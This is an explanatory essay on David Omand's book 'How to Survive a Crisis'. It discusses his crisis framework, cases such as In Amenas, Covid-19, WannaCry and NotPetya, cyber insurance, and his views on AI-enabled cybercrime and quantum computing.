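# David Omand's "How to Survive a Crisis": resilience, past disasters and emerging technology

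## What is the book, and what does Omand mean by a crisis?

*How to Survive a Crisis* (2023) is a book by Sir David Omand, a retired British civil servant who held several senior posts in intelligence and security. It is about preparing for shocks such as terrorist attacks, pandemics, floods and cyberattacks, and getting through them when preparation falls short. Omand wrote it for governments, businesses and families.

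Omand directed GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, from 1996 to 1997. He was then permanent secretary, the most senior official, at the Home Office, the ministry for policing and internal security, until 2000. In 2002 he took up the new post of UK Security and Intelligence Coordinator, in which he answered to the prime minister for counterterrorism strategy, "homeland security" and the professional health of the intelligence agencies. He also sat for seven years on the Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for ministers. He is now a visiting professor in war studies at King's College London, and his profile there, *Professor Sir David Omand GCB*, lists leadership in crisis among his research subjects. He writes as an insider and pays tribute in the introduction to his former colleagues and the ministers he served. Those ties are relevant to his judgments of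 how well the British system of government works.

Viking published *How to Survive a Crisis* in hardback in June 2023. Penguin published the paperback in June 2024, with a new foreword by Omand dated March 2024. The book has three parts. "Lessons in preparation" and "The arc of crisis" have five chapters each, and "Lessons in looking ahead" has one chapter, on what Omand calls total crisis, followed by a conclusion. Every chapter ends with practical "takeaways" for households, businesses and government.

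Omand offers readers three conclusions. First, with preparation and careful handling, most sudden emergencies need not become crises, and a crisis need not lead to disaster. Second, people should look for slowly growing problems and act on them early, because it may be too late once they come to a head. Third, the country needs a national effort to make itself resilient.

### Emergencies, crises and disasters

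For Omand, an emergency is a serious disruption that prepared plans and trained services can handle. Even the best-run places have emergencies. His example in the 2024 foreword is the volcanic eruption near the Icelandic town of Grindavík in December 2023. The authorities read the warning signs, evacuated about 4,000 people and followed plans they had practised, and Omand writes that Iceland did not go into crisis.

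For Omand, a crisis begins when the pace and scale of events threaten to overwhelm even the planned response, so that those in charge lose control. He sees it as an unstable state. With good preparation, help arrives quickly and the crisis shrinks back into a manageable emergency. Otherwise it may become a disaster, where nobody can regain control and the most anyone can do is limit the harm. He counts the 2022 floods in Pakistan as such a disaster.

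He also gives the definition in British government guidance, which describes a crisis as "an abnormal and unstable situation that threatens an organization's strategic objectives, reputation or viability". The wording matches that of a 2014 British Standard, BS 11200, which the Emergency Planning College quotes in *How Do Incidents and Crises Differ?* The two definitions overlap, but the official one depends on what an organisation stands to lose, while Omand's depends on whether the people in charge are still in control. A company facing a ruinous lawsuit might fit the official definition even though its managers still control everything they normally do.

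Omand's three-step scale is not standard terminology in the British government. The government's central manual for national emergencies, *The Amber Book* (2025), uses "emergency" and "crisis" interchangeably. But some of his thinking appears in the manual under other names, such as the "acute phase" in which officials must act urgently "to regain control".

Omand uses what he calls the rubber levers test to tell when an emergency has become a crisis. Warning lights flash on the control panel, those in charge pull the usual levers, and nothing happens on the ground. In a BBC radio interview when the book came out, reported by Professional Security, he called the experience "really scary". By March 2026 he was putting more weight on ignorance than on loss of control. He told The International Risk Podcast, in the episode *Securing the State*, that part of his definition of a crisis is that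 the person at the top does not know what to do. If they knew, he said, they would take the plan out of the cupboard, ring the emergency services and manage an emergency. He added that determined and experienced chief executives find this position the most threatening.

The test can confirm a crisis only once people are already in trouble, so it gives no warning.

Omand largely avoids the phrase "crisis management". He agrees with practitioners who find it misleading, because in his experience the people who are supposed to be managing a real crisis too often end up controlled by events. He writes instead of "crisis survival", which he compares to inching along a high wire, trying not to fall into disaster before reaching the solid ground of emergency management.

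For the size of a crisis he gives a formula:

Severity = intensity + extent + duration

Intensity is the force of the first shock on the people it hits. Extent is how far the damage spreads into other parts of life, and duration is how long it takes to reach a new normal. Omand says "crisis" is the right word when all three become acute. The formula is better read as a checklist than as a literal sum, because none of the terms has a unit and Omand himself says that they drive one another. A deeper shock spreads more widely, and wider disruption takes longer to sort out. The Amber Book has a very similar formula, in which severity depends on the scope, scale and duration of harm.

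### Sudden-impact crises, slow-burn crises and resilience

Omand divides crises by how they arrive. A sudden-impact crisis, such as a terrorist attack, an industrial accident or an earthquake, comes with little or no warning, so people have to respond with whatever they already have. He calls these "come as you are" events, which is why he puts great weight on training, exercises and earlier investment.

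A slow-burn crisis grows for months or years out of a problem that people have overlooked, ignored or failed to understand. Omand compares it to a cigarette end dropped on dry moss, which smoulders with only a wisp of smoke until the wind gets up. In the 2026 interview he gave a business example in which sales in one region fall year after year, senior managers ignore the numbers, and then the market notices.

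Omand thinks slow-burn crises can be the harder kind, even though in principle there is time to stop them. The early signals are weak, and acting on them costs money now for a benefit that may never be visible, so leaders are tempted to leave the matter to their successors. Meanwhile the problem gets worse, and when it finally erupts it may be almost impossible to solve. Official doctrine has a similar category, the "rising tide" crisis, but the Amber Book defines it by a lead time of days, weeks or months. Omand's category is as much about neglect as time, and the neglect can go on for years.

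His remedy for both is resilience, or "bouncebackability", meaning the ability to absorb a shock, avoid lasting disruption and resume normal life. Physical resilience depends on how vulnerable the supply of power, water, telecommunications and health care is. Psychological resilience, which he calls moral, is the fortitude of the public under great stress. His example is the people of Ukraine's towns and cities, who held up under bombardment after 2022 even when their infrastructure was badly damaged. A country that had spent heavily on infrastructure could therefore still be fragile if its public lacked this fortitude.

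Omand wants more than "bouncing back", which suggests a return to the old state of affairs. He writes that the normality after a crisis should be more resilient and incorporate the lessons of that crisis. UK government guidance on organisational resilience describes a similar shift, from preparing and recovering towards reducing risk and adapting to future conditions.

### The arc of crisis at In Amenas

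Omand's "arc of crisis" is the typical course of a crisis. The first signs of trouble are followed by confusion, as people search for evidence of what is going wrong. Then the situation becomes clearer, those in charge commit to action, and a period of consolidation and clearing up leads to a new normal. Omand introduces the idea through the January 2013 attack on In Amenas, a natural gas plant in the Algerian desert near the Libyan border. The plant was a joint venture of BP, the Norwegian state oil company Statoil (now Equinor) and the Algerian state company Sonatrach.

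The account starts in Colorado, where Kristi Wysocki woke at 1 a.m. on 16 January to a text from her husband Steve, an engineer at the plant: "I love you. Bad problems. Will call later." A few seconds later he texted again to say that it was a terror attack. He was hiding with a colleague. Kristi rang BP in London and the US State Department, and alerted the FBI, which made sure that the phone networks did not cut the men off. Another worker, crouching on the floor of a bus under attack, texted his wife to call the US embassy. According to Omand, nobody outside knew of the attack until Steve texted Kristi.

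By then, militants had captured the plant. They had crossed from Libya and needed no more than 15 minutes to take control, and the site's private guards were unarmed, according to the BBC's *Algerian gas plant siege*. The attackers seized about 700 people.

In the confusion that followed, the companies struggled at first to keep up with events, then worked together to assess the danger to the hostages and to those still in hiding. They also shielded the families from the press, partly so that nobody would accidentally reveal something that could endanger a rescue. Gjerde recounts in *Gas from high-risk Algeria*, a history for the Norwegian Petroleum Museum, that Statoil set up a reception centre in Norway where survivors could meet their families and get psychological help.

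The attackers' demands included an end to French military operations in Mali. The Algerian government refused to negotiate, and on 17 January its forces attacked without consulting the American, British or Norwegian governments. Helicopter gunships fired on vehicles in which the militants were moving hostages. When the siege ended after four days, 39 foreign hostages, an Algerian security guard and 29 attackers were dead, while 685 Algerian workers and 107 foreigners had survived.

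Omand says the assault "could have ended in outright disaster", so he evidently thinks it did not. Whether the forty deaths made it a disaster is a matter of judgement, and his scale has no threshold for deciding.

The rubber levers test gives a clearer result, because the companies had almost no levers to pull. The decision that ended the siege belonged to a government that consulted none of the others. In *Publication of the investigation report on the In Amenas terrorist attack* (2013), Statoil's own investigators identified nothing that the company could have done differently during the attack to change the outcome, and they called its response effective and professional. Statoil commissioned the investigation, but the investigators were harsh about other matters. Security at the site relied on the Algerian army, and neither Statoil nor the joint venture had imagined a large armed force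 reaching the plant. Omand calls this a significant failure of scenario planning, and adds that responsibility for security on the site was unclear and that physical security had been an afterthought.

These findings complicate his use of In Amenas as the model of a sudden-impact crisis, one that blew up "out of a clear sky". The same investigation described chronic security problems and found that Statoil had missed multiple warning signs, according to Reuters' *Statoil reveals chronic weak security at Algerian plant before deadly attack* (2013). The British inquest later heard that the site lacked even reinforced steel gates and speed bumps, as Energy Voice reported. It also heard that the British government had intelligence of a plan to kidnap British workers in Algeria, but that an "unnecessary and unintentional" delay kept it from being passed on before the attack, as Pennink (2015)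 reported in *'Unnecessary and unintentional' delay allowed Algerian terrorists to siege oil plant*. In Amenas therefore seems to have been both a sudden crisis and a slow one. This arguably helps Omand's case, since the long-standing weakness that the attack exploited was the part that the companies could have fixed.

The arc continued after the siege ended. Omand writes that the inquests and investigations took "the best part of a year", but they took longer. Statoil published its findings, with 19 recommendations, in September 2013. The British inquest opened in September 2014 and heard about 70 witnesses, according to Serjeants' Inn Chambers' *Coroner concludes In Amenas hostages were 'unlawfully killed'* (2015). In February 2015, more than two years after the attack, the coroner found that the militants had unlawfully killed seven British residents, although bullets from Algerian forces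 had probably hit two of them.

The lawsuits lasted even longer. In July 2015 a badly injured former BP engineer sued the company for more than $100 million, as DeBenedetto reported in *Ex-Worker Sues BP Over Fatal Plant Attack In Algeria* (2015). Hart Energy reported that the families of two dead BP employees, Carlos Estrada Valencia and Sebastian John, went to the High Court in London the following year, after BP had denied liability. In March 2019 the law firm Healys announced a settlement between two bereaved families and an oil company it did not name, in *Bereaved Families Of Algeria Terrorist Attack Victims Receive Compensation* (2019).

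The plant itself recovered sooner. Gjerde says part of it was running again within about a month, though Omand puts the return to full production at about eighteen months. Statoil's staff returned to normal rotation in September 2014, once the company had checked that the new security measures were in place, according to Statoil's *Resuming ordinary operations at In Amenas* (2014).

In the March 2026 interview, Omand called this long tail a "hidden final phase" of calling to account and, if necessary, retribution, with inquests if people have died and shareholders demanding dismissals if a company has lost much of its value. The book already covered the inquiries and court cases, but in the interview he also advised people in the middle of a crisis to set aside a little time to think about how this phase will go. His interviewer, the crisis consultant Dominic Bowen, preferred to call the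 phase "lessons learned". Bowen thought only one of the 25 companies he had helped through crises the year before had been willing to go through with it.

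## How does he say crises can be foreseen and survived, and which past crises support it?

Omand advises leaders to look for trouble early, decide which risks to spend money on, act quickly when a crisis begins, and earn enough trust beforehand that people believe them. He supports each step with past crises, though some fit better than others.

### Foreseeing and warning

To foresee crises, Omand uses SEES, a four-part model from his earlier book *How Spies Think* (2020). He applied it to Covid-19 in *Natural Hazards and National Security* (2021). Situational awareness means establishing what is happening, when, where and to whom, such as how many people have the virus and in which towns. Explanation means working out why the data look as they do. Higher infection rates in some minority communities might come from crowded housing, jobs that involve contact with the public, or diabetes, and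 each explanation calls for a different policy. Analysts should keep the explanation with the least evidence against it. Estimation means using that explanation to predict what will happen next, including the effect of a given intervention.

The last part, strategic notice, means becoming aware of the kinds of event that could occur, early enough to prepare for them, and does not require predicting that they will. At the launch of *How Spies Think*, Omand said that most of the information needed for it is public, and suggested putting the people who study natural hazards in rooms next to the intelligence analysts (*Book Launch*, 2020).

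Britain had strategic notice of a pandemic, though of influenza rather than a coronavirus. Since 2008 its public risk register had ranked pandemic influenza as the most worrying risk, judged by likelihood and impact together. On that basis, Omand argued in King's College London's *Learning to be less surprised by surprises like Covid-19* that a coronavirus outbreak was no strategic surprise. He cited Exercise Cygnus in 2016 as a test of plans for a coronavirus pandemic, but it simulated influenza.

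A warning is useless if nobody acts on it, and Omand uses the term "warning failure" for cases where leaders hear a warning but do not listen. In the same article he describes an effective warning as "a loud shout to senior leadership". The person giving it makes a strong claim about a worrying development, explains why it matters, and illustrates how current policies may fail. The last step is probably the hardest, since it means telling ministers that their own policy may not work.

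How sure should an analyst be before shouting? Claver and Reyn (2024), reviewing the book in *Militaire Spectator*, a Dutch military journal, report Omand's answer: nobody can determine the threshold, but a false alarm is better than silence. Elementary decision theory gives a more exact version. If acting on a warning costs C, and would avoid a loss of L should the event occur, then acting is worthwhile when

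probability of the event > C / L

If mobilising costs £1 million and would avoid £100 million of damage, a 1% chance of that damage is enough to justify it. Omand's preference for false alarms is sound where precautions cost little compared with the loss, but weaker where the precaution is itself ruinous, such as closing most of an economy. It also doesn't account for how a false alarm affects the next warning. Omand writes in *Investing in resilience* that one reason leaders ignore warnings is that they don't trust the people providing them, and a run of false alarms is an obvious way to lose that trust.

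The fall of Kabul to the Taliban in August 2021 is one of Omand's examples of a slow-burn crisis. Claver and Reyn, who work at the Dutch Ministry of Defence, agree that there was enough information, with plenty of signs that the Western-backed government was fragile and the Taliban determined. They think the problem was a failure to understand tipping points, such as the withdrawal of American air support and the sudden flight of President Ghani, and they regret that Omand overlooks them.

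Claver and Reyn state their objection too strongly. In the book, Omand describes a smouldering cigarette end that reaches a "tipping point" before it becomes a wildfire, and they themselves note that he quotes Hemingway on going bankrupt "gradually and then suddenly". But he does not seem to offer a way to find the tipping point in advance.

It may be impossible to foresee a collapse. Suppose an army has 100 garrisons that behave as in sociologists' threshold models. One will surrender unprompted, another once one has surrendered, another once two have, and so on. The first surrender then leads to all the others. But if the second garrison holds out until two others have surrendered, the collapse stops after one. The day before the first surrender, an observer counting surrenders would see no difference between the two armies.

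Tipping points therefore limit how much estimation can achieve, but they strengthen the case for strategic notice, because a government that cannot predict when a collapse will happen can still have an evacuation ready. The reviewers' argument about triggers is stronger, because Washington decided when its own air support would end, and Omand's estimation step should examine the effect of such a decision.

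His other main example is the Hamas attack on Israel on 7 October 2023. Omand wrote about it in the 2024 foreword, less than six months later, and relied partly on leaks. According to the leaks, Israeli military intelligence had detected at least some of Hamas's preparations, but senior officers dismissed the analysis as unrealistic. Just before the attack, the internal security service, Shin Bet, received worrying signals from Gaza and took them to mean a small operation, perhaps a kidnapping. In SEES terms, Israeli intelligence had data but explained it wrongly. Omand suspects that a deeper cause was Israeli policy, which seems to have been based on the assumption that Hamas could not attack on such a scale. He leaves the verdict to an eventual Israeli commission of inquiry.

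Omand recommends planning for a reasonable worst-case scenario, the most severe plausible version of a risk. He says Israel should have planned for the failure of its policy of containing Hamas in Gaza. He concedes that if the army had kept forces ready for a Hamas attack, some ministers would have accused it of planning for their policy to fail.

Somebody also has to decide what counts as plausible, and officers who thought the attack unrealistic would have left it out of the scenario too. The companies at In Amenas made the same misjudgment. Worst-case planning helps only if the people who write the scenarios are free to doubt the policy, which is presumably why Omand wants planners to have the confidence to be "contrarians".

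### Weighing risks, alone and together

To decide how much to spend on a danger, Omand uses a formula that he says he "quite shamelessly stole from the City of London":

Level of risk = likelihood × vulnerability × initial impact × duration of disruption

The formula underlies CONTEST, the British counterterrorism strategy that Omand presented to the Cabinet in early 2003. He told The International Risk Podcast that the strategy aimed to reduce the risk from terrorism, without trying to eliminate it, until people could go about their normal business "freely and with confidence". Its four strands roughly match the formula. Pursue and Prevent lower the likelihood of an attack, Protect lowers vulnerability, and Prepare limits the impact and duration. Omand wanted some of each because some terrorists will always get through.

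As an invented example, suppose a town has a 2% chance of a severe flood each year, and that a flood would cost it £1 billion. The chance of at least one flood in 25 years is 1 − 0.98²⁵, or about 40%. Over a five-year parliament it is under 10%, which helps explain why politicians put off preparing for such risks. The expected loss is £20 million a year. Defences that halve the town's vulnerability would reduce this to £10 million, saving £250 million on average over 25 years. The present value of that saving depends on how heavily the government discounts the future, which Omand calls a political choice. There is also about a 60% chance that no flood comes in those 25 years, which would make the defences look like a waste of money.

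The formula has limits even for a single risk. It gives the same score to a frequent nuisance and a rare catastrophe if their average losses match. Omand's team therefore also asked how to minimise the worst harm a determined enemy could do, and the government spent heavily on securing the Sellafield nuclear site. The formula also treats its factors as independent, which suits floods better than terrorism, because terrorists who meet a stronger defence will look for a weaker one. After airlines fitted lockable steel cockpit doors, Omand said, hijackings almost stopped and terrorists turned to smuggling bombs on board.

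Shocks that coincide are a more serious problem. Suppose two shocks each have a 5% chance in a given year. If they are independent, both will strike in the same year about once in 400 years. If the first raises the chance of the second to 50%, both will do so about once in 40 years. A planner who assesses each risk separately would miss the difference.

In his foreword, Omand mentions the banking crisis of 2007–08 only in a clause, as proof that "even highly unlikely combinations of events do happen". He is just as brief in his 2021 article, where he calls the crash a "long-tailed" event. He doesn't explain in either how the failures combined, so the crisis does little to support his argument. He may also be drawing the wrong lesson from it. Many of the losses were linked, since falling house prices hurt borrowers, lenders and investors together, and a combination that would be highly unlikely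 if its parts were independent may be fairly likely when they are linked.

Omand is clearer about insurance. Insurers fear correlated claims, and Covid-19 produced claims for illness and bereavement along with large ones for interrupted business.

Omand's best example of a hidden link comes from the fuel shortages of 2000. A major teaching hospital had its own emergency fuel but still cancelled complex operations because its contractor couldn't supply packs of sterilised instruments. The contractor had priority access to fuel too, but it ran out of shrink-wrap for the packs because nobody had identified the firm that made the wrap as essential.

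The 2023 risk register lists 89 risks, which make 3,916 possible pairs, so planning for every combination is hopeless. Omand would prioritise measures that help against many kinds of shock, such as spare stocks, local manufacturing and dormant capacity.

### Responding early, and knowing when to break the rules

Managers who have been through a crisis often tell Omand that they wish they had put their organisation on a "war footing" sooner. This is hard when most staff can see nothing wrong. One executive said that one of her loneliest moments as a leader was telling her board that its priorities had to change to avert a collapse of market confidence.

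Omand's model of early action is the evacuation of Grindavík on 10 November 2023, more than five weeks before the eruption. But the Icelandic authorities had advantages that few governments have: measurable tremors, a known location and a small population used to volcanoes.

Covid-19 is Omand's main example of a badly handled crisis. He blames Boris Johnson, then prime minister, for missing the first five meetings on the virus in COBR, the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms, where the government coordinates its response to emergencies. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Extract of Minutes of the COBR Novel Coronavirus (M)(1) meeting* (2024) confirms that the health secretary, Matt Hancock, chaired the meeting of 24 January 2020. Omand thinks this sent the wrong signal, because it presented a national and economic emergency as a matter for the health department. He also criticises Johnson's office for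 improvising the response when a well-understood system already existed.

The official findings support much of this. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* describes a lack of urgency, decision-makers who often sidelined the Cabinet, and a "toxic and chaotic culture" at the centre of government. The inquiry found that the lockdown of 23 March 2020 should have come a week earlier. It estimates from modelling that there would then have been about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July. With earlier restrictions, the country might have needed a shorter lockdown or none.

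However, the inquiry's findings give less support to Omand's belief that enough of the crisis machinery was in place. It found that the widespread view that Britain was well prepared had made matters worse. It also blamed limited testing, which hid the spread of the virus, and Johnson's presence at COBR would not have made more tests available.

The four governments of the UK also provide a rough test of how much good process matters. In Wales the whole Cabinet took part and mostly decided by consensus, but it received advice on 5 October 2020 to tighten restrictions and waited until 23 October to impose a two-week "firebreak". Scotland left power with a small group of ministers, who brought in strict local measures quickly that autumn and avoided a nationwide lockdown. These are only two cases, and the countries differed in other ways, but they suggest that an inclusive process does not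 guarantee speed.

Protective equipment is a stronger case for preparation. Omand told Camdenist in 2023 that Britain knew the lessons of SARS, an earlier coronavirus, but never connected them with the need to have enough equipment. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Failures and systemic flaws left frontline workers without adequate PPE* (2026) attributes delays in getting equipment to health and care staff to inadequate planning, among other failures. The UK governments wasted £9.9 billion of the £14.9 billion they spent on protective equipment, according to STV News' *Billions of taxpayers' money wasted on PPE failures, Covid inquiry finds*. A stockpile would not have saved all of that money, since the inquiry also criticised a "VIP lane" that gave priority to offers from people with political connections.

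Omand's favourable example from the pandemic is the Vaccine Taskforce, a temporary body through which the government brought in outside experts to secure vaccines. In December 2020 Britain became the first country to approve a Covid vaccine and begin vaccinating. Omand thinks vaccines saved the country from "a true disaster", but he credits earlier investment in the technology by governments and companies, which gave the taskforce existing work to build on. The taskforce was also a new body outside the usual government structures, so he cannot be objecting to all ad hoc arrangements.

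Two terrorist attacks in 2017 raise the same issue for emergency responders. At London Bridge, armed police arrived within eight minutes of the first emergency call and shot the attackers dead, while paramedics and hospitals followed practised plans. Eight victims died, but Omand says it could have been much worse. After the Manchester Arena bombing, which killed 22 people, fire and rescue crews stayed well outside the area because safety rules appeared to require it. The public inquiry concluded that this lost time that could have saved lives, and that successes in emergency medical care came from individuals willing to accept risk, even outside normal protocols.

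Omand reconciles procedure with improvisation by citing a Cabinet Office official's saying that you have to understand the rules inside out to know when to break them. His 2021 article adds that the centre should set a clear direction and pass more authority to people on the spot the worse the crisis is. This explains why he can defend procedure in Downing Street and improvisation in Manchester. But a fire officer still can't know from this advice, at the time, whether breaking a particular rule will save lives or add to the casualties.

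### Keeping trust

Delegation and public advice both depend on people believing what they hear. Omand advises leaders never to spin a crisis, because their first statements may well prove false. He also wants them to apologise early, even if they later turn out not to be at fault. Company lawyers object that apologising admits guilt. Omand thinks that courts understand the difference between an apology and an admission, but he gives no case to prove it.

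His main example is BP's handling of the Deepwater Horizon explosion in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, which killed 11 people and caused a huge oil spill. In *When bad things happen*, Rees (2024) summarises the book's account, in which BP's chief executive, Tony Hayward, said he wanted his life back and its chairman said the company cared about "the little people". Rees, who ran business coverage at Sky News at the time, writes that such mistakes contributed to BP losing a quarter of its market value. How much they contributed is unclear, because investors were also reacting to the costs of the clean-up, fines and lawsuits.

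Hayward apologised for BP in television advertisements and before Congress, but this did little for the company's standing. That better fits Omand's other claim, that a reputation has to be earned before it is needed. BP had already mishandled the public response to a fire at its Texas City refinery in 2005 and an oil spill in Alaska in 2006.

When asked for a single lesson, Omand told the podcast that colleagues should tell each other the truth, because staff who fear the boss hide problems until they are too large to fix. Covid-19 is better evidence for this than BP. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that misleading assurances from the health department helped keep decision-makers from recognising the threat.

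### Hindsight and the crises that never happened

Omand knows that these judgments are easier to make afterwards. He described how MI5 officers following a suspect saw him meet a man they did not know, who later became one of the London bombers of July 2005. They had to choose which man to follow, and for all they knew the two were exchanging the address of a pizza parlour. Omand's test is whether a reasonable, well-trained person would have made the same choice with the information available then. Baroness Hallett, who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, made a similar allowance in its *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025), saying that ministers often had no right answer, though she still judged their response "too little, too late".

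This test is fair to individuals, but it does not account for how the cases were chosen. Most of Omand's examples are known because something went badly wrong, and investigators who search back through enough records will usually find a warning. Suppose a security service receives 1,000 similar warnings and ten of them precede attacks. Investigators would find a warning before every attack, even though 99% of the warnings were false. Acting on all of them might still be right if precautions take little money or effort, but nobody could tell without counting the 990 that came to nothing. His cases show how leaders can miss a warning, but not how often a warning of that kind deserves action.

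Successful prevention is harder still to study. Omand recalled that MI5 and the police had stopped 43 late-stage terrorist plots since March 2017, but also told The International Risk Podcast that he had never come across an objective measure of success, "because it's about counterfactuals". Measuring it would require knowing what would have happened without the strategy, the money and the concrete. The closest he comes to a clear before-and-after comparison is the near-disappearance of hijacking after airlines fitted new cockpit doors. The Covid-19 inquiry had to use a model to estimate how many deaths an earlier lockdown would have prevented, and Omand wrote in 2021 that the results of pandemic modelling depend on the assumptions the analyst chooses.

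## What does he say about cyberattacks, false information and AI?

Two of the eleven chapters in Omand's book, "Protecting against cyber crises" and "Keeping going through cyber disruption", are about cyberattacks, but the book contains very little about AI. Most of his published remarks on AI come from articles and interviews after the hardback appeared.

### WannaCry and NotPetya

The publisher's page for Omand lists the WannaCry attack of May 2017 among the catastrophes the book draws lessons from. WannaCry was ransomware, malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that attackers can demand payment to unlock them. It was also a worm, so it could spread between computers without anybody opening an attachment.

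The weakness that WannaCry exploited was already public. The US National Security Agency had found a flaw in the way Windows computers share files over a network and built a tool to exploit it. Microsoft released a fix on 14 March 2017. A month later a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool, which it had obtained from the agency. On 12 May the attackers, whom the American and British governments later identified as North Korean, released WannaCry, which used the tool to enter computers whose owners had not installed the fix. That evening Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, registered a web address that the program tried to contact before encrypting anything, which halted most of the spread.

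The National Audit Office, which examines British government spending, found that the attack disrupted about a third of the 236 NHS trusts in England and infected nearly 600 GP practices. NHS England estimated that hospitals and clinics cancelled about 19,000 appointments. The Department of Health later put the cost at £92 million, most of it for IT work after the attack.

The infected organisations were all running versions of Windows that were out of date or lacked the fix. NHS Digital, the health service's technology body, had told trusts in March and April to install it, and the auditors concluded that basic IT security would have prevented the attack. For the NHS, WannaCry was a sudden shock made possible by long neglect, much like In Amenas. Maria Prevezianou made a similar argument in a 2021 book chapter. According to *WannaCry as a Creeping Crisis* (2022), a summary on a University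 of St Andrews website, she treats the attack as a threat that developed unseen, and wants states to take the lead in warning of such threats. But the NHS had warnings, and the department had no formal way to check whether trusts had acted on them, which makes this a good example of what Omand calls warning failure.

A second attack, now known as NotPetya, followed in June 2017. It started in Ukraine, through an update to a widely used accounting program, and spread through the networks of multinational companies with offices there. It looked like ransomware, but victims could not recover their files even if they paid. The Irish Times, in its June 2023 review of Omand's book, reported that the attack locked a tenth of Ukraine's computers and that the drug company Merck lost 15,000 machines in 90 seconds, which is far too fast for anyone to intervene.

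The shipping company Maersk avoided losing everything in a malware attack only because a power cut in Ghana had taken one office computer offline. That computer held the only surviving copy of data the company could not replace. The malware destroyed the other copies because they were all connected to the network. Omand told The International Risk Podcast that any sufficiently complicated system will occasionally fail through an unusual combination of faults, an idea he took from the sociologist Charles Perrow's work on "normal accidents". His remedy is buffering, so that one fault does not bring down the whole system. Maersk's offline computer served as a buffer by luck. A backup is useful only if the event that destroys the original can't reach it.

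The reviewer says the book repeatedly warns that others will copy attacks like those on Ireland's health service and on universities in Cork and Galway, which had cost more than €100 million to repair.

### Insuring against an attack on everyone

Insurers can cover house fires because few houses burn down in the same week. Omand thinks cyber insurance is especially vulnerable because a new type of attack could damage many companies around the world at the same time.

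Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, and each has a 1% chance a year of making a £10 million claim. The insurer should expect ten claims a year, costing £100 million. If the claims are independent, £200 million will cover them in all but one or two years in a thousand. Now suppose all the firms use the same software, and the danger is a single attack that has a 1% chance each year of hitting them all. The average cost is still £100 million a year, but the insurer would typically pay nothing for decades and then owe £10 billion at once. Selling policies in more countries would spread the risk of floods, but not the risk of this attack if firms there used the same software.

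Omand suggests that something like Pool Re, a British fund for terrorism insurance, "may well be needed internationally" for cyber insurance. The government helped to set up Pool Re when IRA bombs in British cities made terrorism too risky for reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers. Insurers pay into the fund and draw on it after a large attack, with state backing that Omand puts at £2.5 billion.

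The idea is sensible, but making it work internationally is hard. Pool Re has one treasury behind it and covers losses in one country. A global scheme would need governments to agree in advance who pays when an attack starts in one country and bankrupts companies in thirty others. It would also have to be much larger, since the White House estimated the damage from NotPetya alone at $10 billion.

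The scheme would need rules about which attacks it covers. Merck's insurers refused to pay for NotPetya, calling it an act of war, and the company spent years in the New Jersey courts, which sided with Merck. A state guarantee could also reward neglect. The trusts that WannaCry infected had gone almost two months without installing a free fix, so a public scheme should probably refuse cover to organisations that neglect such basic precautions.

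### AI and quantum computers

In September 2023, Omand thought the main danger with AI was people. He told Camdenist that "the driver here is not the technology itself, but the human motivations". He expected AI to change how information is managed more than anything else, and thought information might matter more than military hardware in deciding future conflicts.

Omand mentions AI once in the March 2024 foreword, when he complains that the British government's 2023 risk register gives only four examples of chronic risks, meaning long-running problems that wear away at society: climate change, antimicrobial resistance, serious and organised crime, and AI. He suggests plastic pollution in the oceans as another. He thinks chronic risks deserve much more attention from the centre of government, but he does not say what it should do about AI.

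Neither the chapter titles nor the introduction of Omand's book mentions AI, though the introduction lists wars, pandemics, famines and "massive cyberattacks" among the raw material for a book on modern crises. This gives little support to Penguin's advertising for the paperback, which names "the threat of AI" in its opening line beside war, terrorism, cyberattack and climate change.

In *Investing in resilience as the key to surviving crises* (June 2024), Omand wrote that the outputs of generative AI would increasingly steer people's lives, and that most of the public did not realise how much daily life already depended on digital systems. He said it was urgent to agree on an ethical framework for building AI into everyday services and to work out how to tell users about its "inherent uncertainties". He also described discoveries about protein folding made using AI as good news.

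He was more specific about the threat in March 2026, when The International Risk Podcast asked which risks concerned him most. He set aside climate change and mass migration and chose advanced technology in the hands of people who want to enrich themselves or harm others. He said large language models can now write their own code, so a person no longer has to be an IT expert to hold a company to ransom. This fits what he said in 2023. The motives are the same, but more people have the means to act on them, which would raise the likelihood of an attack in his risk formula.

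Evidence from 2026 supports a related claim better than this one. Skadden's *Mythos, Glasswing and the View From the UK GCHQ* (2026), a law firm's podcast, reported an official assessment that AI is helping people find software flaws faster and on a larger scale. Organisations that have neglected the basics will be increasingly exposed. In October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language behind much of the web, issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws. The Next Web reported that security researchers had found the flaws in audits using OpenAI and Google models.

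The PHP case shows that AI can help find serious flaws in software that many organisations share. But the people doing the audits were professionals trying to get the flaws fixed, so the case isn't evidence that amateurs can use such flaws for extortion. Besides writing code, an extortionist has to get into a particular company, find something worth locking or stealing, negotiate, and collect the money without getting caught.

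Faster discovery of flaws still endangers organisations that are slow to update their computers. The 59 days between Microsoft's fix and WannaCry were not enough for the NHS. If attackers can use AI to find the flaw behind a fix within days, an organisation that takes two months to update will be exposed for most of that time. The head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence agency, gave a similar warning in December 2026, telling the world to prepare for "a period of broad, complex cyber disruption ahead", according to CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*.

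Omand's other technological worry in the March 2026 interview was quantum computing. Much of today's encryption relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in any useful time, but a large enough quantum computer could. He said most companies' systems would not withstand one. He also expected trouble during the switch to post-quantum cryptography, which uses problems that should be hard for quantum computers too. If some companies have upgraded and their customers or suppliers haven't, he said, messages will bounce back and "it could be chaos".

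Software can often avoid this by falling back on a method that both sides support, but then the message is only as safe as the old encryption. Even so, this could become a slow-burn crisis, because the known fix costs money now and nobody can say when the danger will arrive. Omand may have an interest in the matter, since he sits on the advisory board of Paladin Capital, which invests in cybersecurity start-ups.

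### False information after a crisis

Camdenist asked Omand in 2023 about deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, recordings or videos made with AI. He called for a return to "old fashioned rationality". He wants schools to teach the basics of reasoning directly, because he no longer thinks it is enough for children to pick them up from history and science.

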